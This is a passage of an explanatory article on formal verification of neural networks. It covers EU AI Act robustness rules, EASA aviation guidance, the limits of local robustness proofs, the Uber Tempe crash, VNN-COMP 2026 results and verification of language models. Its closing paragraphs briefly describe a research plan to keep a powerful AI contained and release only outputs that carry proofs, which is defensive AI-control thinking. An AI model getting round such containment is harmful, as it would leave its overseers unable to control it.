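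A proof of local robustness could be good evidence under this article, particularly against small malicious changes to an input. But the article doesn't require a proof, and it doesn't specify how much an input can change before the decision is allowed to change. A provider could rely on tests and a backup system instead. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identified legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they said had received little attention.

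The duty does not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. A lender in the EU therefore has about a year before it must meet Article 15, and any bank that holds back now has other reasons, such as existing financial rules or its own caution.

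Aviation has a separate route under Article 108, which requires EU lawmakers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded in November 2025 by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

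### What the aviation regulator wants to see

EASA's requests are closer to Lomuscio's programme. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) called for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", which is also the starting point of his talks. It suggested that authorities ask applicants how they verified a model's robustness and whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. It named robustness testing as one form of evidence but did not mention formal proof.

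Robustness is also only one of the subjects on which it expects evidence, and a proof would contribute little to several of the others.

| What EASA wants evidence about | What a robustness proof can contribute |
|---|---|
| Robustness of the model | Direct evidence, for the changes and inputs that the engineer specified |
| Performance across the operational domain | Partial evidence, because local proofs cover only regions around chosen inputs |
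| Selection, labelling and representativeness of data | None |
| Explanations and known limitations | No explanations, though counterexamples reveal some limitations |
| Human role, override and recovery | None |
| Changes in data and performance after deployment | None directly; an updated model needs new proofs |

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes Lomuscio's, in a joint project that reported in April 2023. EASA concluded that these methods can help to meet several key certification objectives, including those on robustness. The project tried the methods on a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. This is a less demanding test than Boeing's runway detector, since maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground. Even so, the partners concluded that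 the tools needed further development to handle larger models and inputs with many dimensions, and they recommended no particular method.

The rules for the most autonomous systems are also unfinished. EASA divides aviation AI into levels, from level 0, for systems that only process information, to level 3, for advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time. Its March 2024 guidance only goes up to level 2, where a person still supervises. EASA (2026) published its first proposed guidance for level 3 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. A cargo aircraft that flew itself using a neural network would probably belong at level 3, so its maker would need settled certification rules as well as a proof before the aircraft could enter service in Europe.

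## Where his claims are disputed: coverage, requirements and scale

### Coverage: from selected inputs to all scenarios

Lomuscio told Silverman in the 2019 feature that his group wanted proofs that would give "complete confidence that safety critical systems will perform correctly in all scenarios". By March 2025, in the abstract that AISB published, he promised guarantees in a "dense neighbourhood of selected inputs". The two statements are consistent, because the first describes an aim and the second describes what current methods deliver. But guarantees around selected inputs do not establish that a system will perform correctly in all scenarios.

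Let *D* be every input the system could meet in its operational design domain. "All scenarios" then means:

for every *x* in *D*, the decision at *x* is correct.

Local robustness proofs around *n* chosen inputs establish something else:

for each chosen input *x*ᵢ, and every *x* within ε of it, decision(*x*) = decision(*x*ᵢ).

Getting from one to the other would require that the regions cover all of *D*, that the network be right at every chosen input, and that the right answer not change inside any region.

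For images, nobody can cover *D* by adding more regions. Take a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01. Each region spans 0.02 of each pixel's range, so one pixel needs 50 regions, two pixels need 2,500, and the whole image needs 50 to the power of 12,544. Almost all of those regions contain only static that no camera would record, but nobody can write down exactly which ones to leave out.

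For control systems with few inputs, "all scenarios" is a realistic goal, provided that the equations describing the system's motion are accurate. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools on the same sets of problems from the field's annual competition. One set concerns control tasks described by two to six numbers, and its requirements must hold across the entire range of states. Three verifiers settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

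Researchers can sometimes reduce a camera system to a few inputs as well. Another set of problems in the competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its designers replaced the camera with a generative network, which takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings, and produces an image of the view. A proof can then cover a range of positions and headings, and nine tools settled all 60 cases. However, such a proof does not cover views that the generative network cannot produce.

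Camera movement is another way to describe larger regions, though the size of the movement matters. The competition's problems on indoor robots include movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the best verifiers proved 93 of 100 cases. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), from Lomuscio's lab, covers rotations of up to 5 degrees and shifts of up to a metre. On three networks that read handwritten digits, 48% to 63% of cases were robust when the camera rolled, but only 2% to 5% were when it pitched up or down. On a traffic-sign network, no case was robust to any of the six movements.

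For the rest of the domain, engineers have to rely on statistics. Suppose they draw *n* test inputs at random from the conditions of use and the system passes every test. If its failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. After 30,000 passes, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This bound applies to scenarios that no proof covers, but it does not rule out rare failures and holds only while conditions match those in the sample. It also offers little protection against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

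Engineers can estimate how often a network is both correct and provably robust by running a verifier on a random sample of images. One contributor to the competition did this with 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained for robustness. The first network labelled 83.54% of its images correctly, but was both correct and provably robust on only 66.04%, for changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value. A sample that large has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the result describes the whole source of images. This is probably the best use of local proofs as evidence about a domain, but it falls far short of complete confidence because about a third of the images had no guarantee.

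### Requirements: what went wrong in the Uber crash

Lomuscio gave Silverman a real example of an accident that verification should prevent. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. He pointed out that the car's sensors had detected her several seconds before the crash.

The US National Transportation Safety Board confirmed this in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and labelled her a vehicle. Using data from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, the software then labelled her an unknown object, a vehicle and finally a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded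 its record of her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, and never that she would cross.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do for fear of violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By then, the braking Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, and the system was designed not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually with 0.2 seconds left. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

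The timing supports Lomuscio's point about the sensors. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. Uber's limits allowed it to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, reaching that rate over 1.4 seconds, which would have stopped it in about 42 metres. A correct prediction at that moment would have left plenty of room to stop, but a robust neural network would not have been enough to produce one.

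| What went wrong | Type of fault | What network verification could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The label kept changing | Perception | Perhaps exposed the instability, if a neural network chose the labels and the specification covered people pushing bicycles |
| Each new label erased the tracking history | Tracking software | Nothing |
| The design did not allow for jaywalkers | Missing requirement | Nothing |
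| The car delayed braking and could not brake hard to soften an impact | Braking rules | Nothing, because the car followed its design |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking | System design | Nothing |
| The operator was distracted, and Uber supervised its operators poorly | Human supervision | Nothing |

Even the perception fault would have been hard to catch by checking local robustness, which covers only small perturbations of an input. The sensor readings at 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact came from different distances, so they probably differed by far more than that. The system could have been locally robust at both readings and still given each a different wrong label. A more useful requirement would be that the label stays correct as an object gets closer.

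The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. After the crash, Uber changed the software's design rules so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the object's label changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

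Model checking, Lomuscio's older field, partly addresses this criticism because it can test rules about a whole system. For example, an engineer could require that changing an object's label never erases its past positions. A model checker could have found that Uber's design broke this rule, but only if somebody had thought of the rule first.

### Who writes the specification

In the competition, whoever contributes a set of problems also writes its specifications. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how much longer a component will last, the same kind of task as in its project with EASA. Its engineers understood the equipment and could specify what the networks should do. They required the estimate to stay stable under sensor errors, to move in the right direction as readings change, and to fall within an expected range in given conditions. Seven verifiers settled all 62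 cases, and 17 of the results were counterexamples.

Another set of problems shows how a specification can differ from the world it describes. It tests neural networks that plan the output of power stations, and requires that small changes in demand never lead to a plan that badly breaks the grid's limits. The designers acknowledge that their changes in demand do "not exactly match physical laws". The competition's best verifier proved 62 of 69 cases, and the proofs hold for the changes as specified, even if those changes could not occur on a real grid.

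Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes this a general objection. He argues that formal verification needs a complete set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to one. Even with such rules, he says, engineers could rarely get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. A researcher who had written about provably safe AI with Ben Goldhaber agreed with most of these points in a comment on the essay. But he expected proofs to become both more necessary and more practical, because attackers would become much more powerful over the next decade and AI systems would become more mathematically sophisticated.

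Lomuscio has a more immediate defence, because a local robustness requirement needs no theory of roads or runways. An engineer only has to specify that a slightly darker picture of a runway should get the same answer as the original. Dickson's objection is therefore weak against the proofs Lomuscio's group has published, but much stronger against the hope of correct behaviour in all scenarios, which would require a definition of "correct" for each one.

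### Scale: the 2026 competition

The competition is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, and the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets. None of the tools came from Imperial or Safe Intelligence, so the results measure the field and not Lomuscio's own software. Safe Intelligence did help pay for the computing.

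The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. It combines bound propagation with splitting each problem into smaller ones, and runs on graphics processors. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 cases with no incorrect results.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
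|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 1–150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

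The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though in some only one pixel could change. It left 77 of 200 cases unsettled for vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, even though those networks had only two or three layers and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. Transformers are hard to verify because their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which makes tight bounds difficult to calculate.

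The competition also tests whether the verifiers can be trusted. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955, partly because of a bug that spoiled its counterexamples. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than any other tool. The organisers accepted them, but the set's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose a faulty verifier. ACT gave 10 incorrect results elsewhere. A program can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound, so the organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

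### The 300-million-parameter result

Safe Intelligence has reported results on larger networks than these. In 2025 it reported validating image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, according to a profile of the company by AI Engineer, a conference where the company's staff have spoken. The method was H²V. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) describes the method and reports tests on large image classifiers, including vision transformers, and on networks that classify video.

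H²V deals with geometric changes to an image, such as rotation, scaling and shifting, which take only a few numbers to describe, however many pixels the image has. It uses a Hilbert curve, a single line that winds through the whole space of possible changes, so that one number, *t*, can represent any combination of them. It then searches along the curve for the lowest margin over a rival answer.

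Testing points on the line cannot rule out a dip between them. To do that, H²V uses a Hölder bound, which limits how quickly the margin can change:

|margin(*t*) − margin(*t*′)| ≤ *L* × |*t* − *t*′|ᵖ

Here *L* is a constant and *p* is a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose *p* = 1 and the margin is 1 at both *t* = 0 and *t* = 1. If *L* = 1, the margin cannot fall below 0.5 anywhere between them, so the network is robust. If *L* = 4, the margin could fall as low as −1 at the midpoint, and the method would need more points.

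The guarantee therefore depends on *L* being large enough. *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (2017) describes how a search can have guaranteed bounds when such a constant is known, but H²V has to estimate *L* from the points it has tried. If the true value is 4 and the estimate is 1, H²V could classify a fragile network as robust.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on the wrong minimum and give an incorrect result. They identify conditions under which H²V is provably sound, but also use it outside those conditions, with rules of thumb to reduce the risk of error. They found no incorrect results on a large set of benchmarks, including problems from the competition and SoundnessBench, a collection designed to catch faulty verifiers. This is encouraging, but outside the soundness conditions the evidence comes from testing, which Lomuscio considers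 inadequate for the networks themselves. The paper's title fairly describes the method as "validation".

An earlier method from his group, presented in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), made the opposite trade-off. It calculates provably sound limits on each pixel and settled up to 32% more cases than previous approaches, but the tests used small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The 300-million figure shows that checks for a few kinds of geometric change can reach large networks, not that anyone can prove those networks robust to noise in every pixel.

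### Language models and agents

Lomuscio is now working on multimodal and agentic AI, which takes verification towards language models, but the competition's sentence-classification problems show how far verification is from handling them. In these problems, a separate program first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a network of about 4,000 parameters. Each specification is a box around some of those numbers, and a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. Willmott acknowledged this gap when he launched Spec27, the company's testing product for agents.

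Gagandeep Singh, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is more optimistic. In a talk abstract published in *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026), he argues that researchers have been too quick to dismiss formal verification as unscalable. He says new methods can certify properties of leading AI systems, such as whether they write secure code or give catastrophic answers in conversation, and that these guarantees generalise better than standard evaluations. He calls formal verification "a necessary foundation" for trustworthy systems at scale.

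A guarantee about a language model often has to take a different form from one about an image classifier, because the model usually picks each word partly at random. The natural target is a limit on the probability of a bad answer. Suppose a program examines the likeliest answers to one prompt and finds that acceptable ones have a total probability of 90% and unacceptable ones 4%. It has not examined the remaining 6%, so the chance of an unacceptable answer is between 4% and 10%. This calculation proves the range without requiring bounds on every node in the network, but it covers only one prompt and needs a rule that a computer can use to decide which answers are acceptable. A guarantee about an agent that takes many steps on live websites would also need a model of how those websites respond.

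Critics doubt that anyone can write such rules for the most serious dangers. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds discusses proposals that would require a formal account of biology. He points out that scientists don't know what much of human RNA does, and calls the task "wildly past the state of the art". He likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Neither he nor Dickson is answering Lomuscio, whose talks are about the reliability of particular models. Their objections would apply to Lomuscio's work if he tried to prove that an agent is safe in general, but much less to a proof that a robot's vision system copes with poor lighting.

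Some advocates of proof would avoid verifying large networks. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes using the networks to write ordinary programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. By November 2025, his team's success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean, a stricter proof system. This approach suits a messaging app, which his team is working on. It would be much harder to apply to runway detection, the kind of task Lomuscio's methods are designed for, because nobody has precisely defined what makes a set of pixels a picture of a runway.

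David Dalrymple until recently ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. His original plan combined proofs with an international agreement that everyone with enough computing power would use AI safely. In *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that such an agreement was no longer politically feasible, partly because of China's efforts to make its own advanced chips. He still thinks the approach is technically feasible, but he now puts more hope in well-behaved AI systems working together against dangerous ones. He sees proof tools as a way for these systems to show each other that their work is reliable.

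In the original programme, Dalrymple planned to keep a powerful AI in a secure container and let out only products that came with proofs, rather than prove that the AI itself was safe. These products could include small neural networks that each do one job, so that, as he put it, "you can check what they do". Verifiers like those in the competition already handle many networks of that kind.
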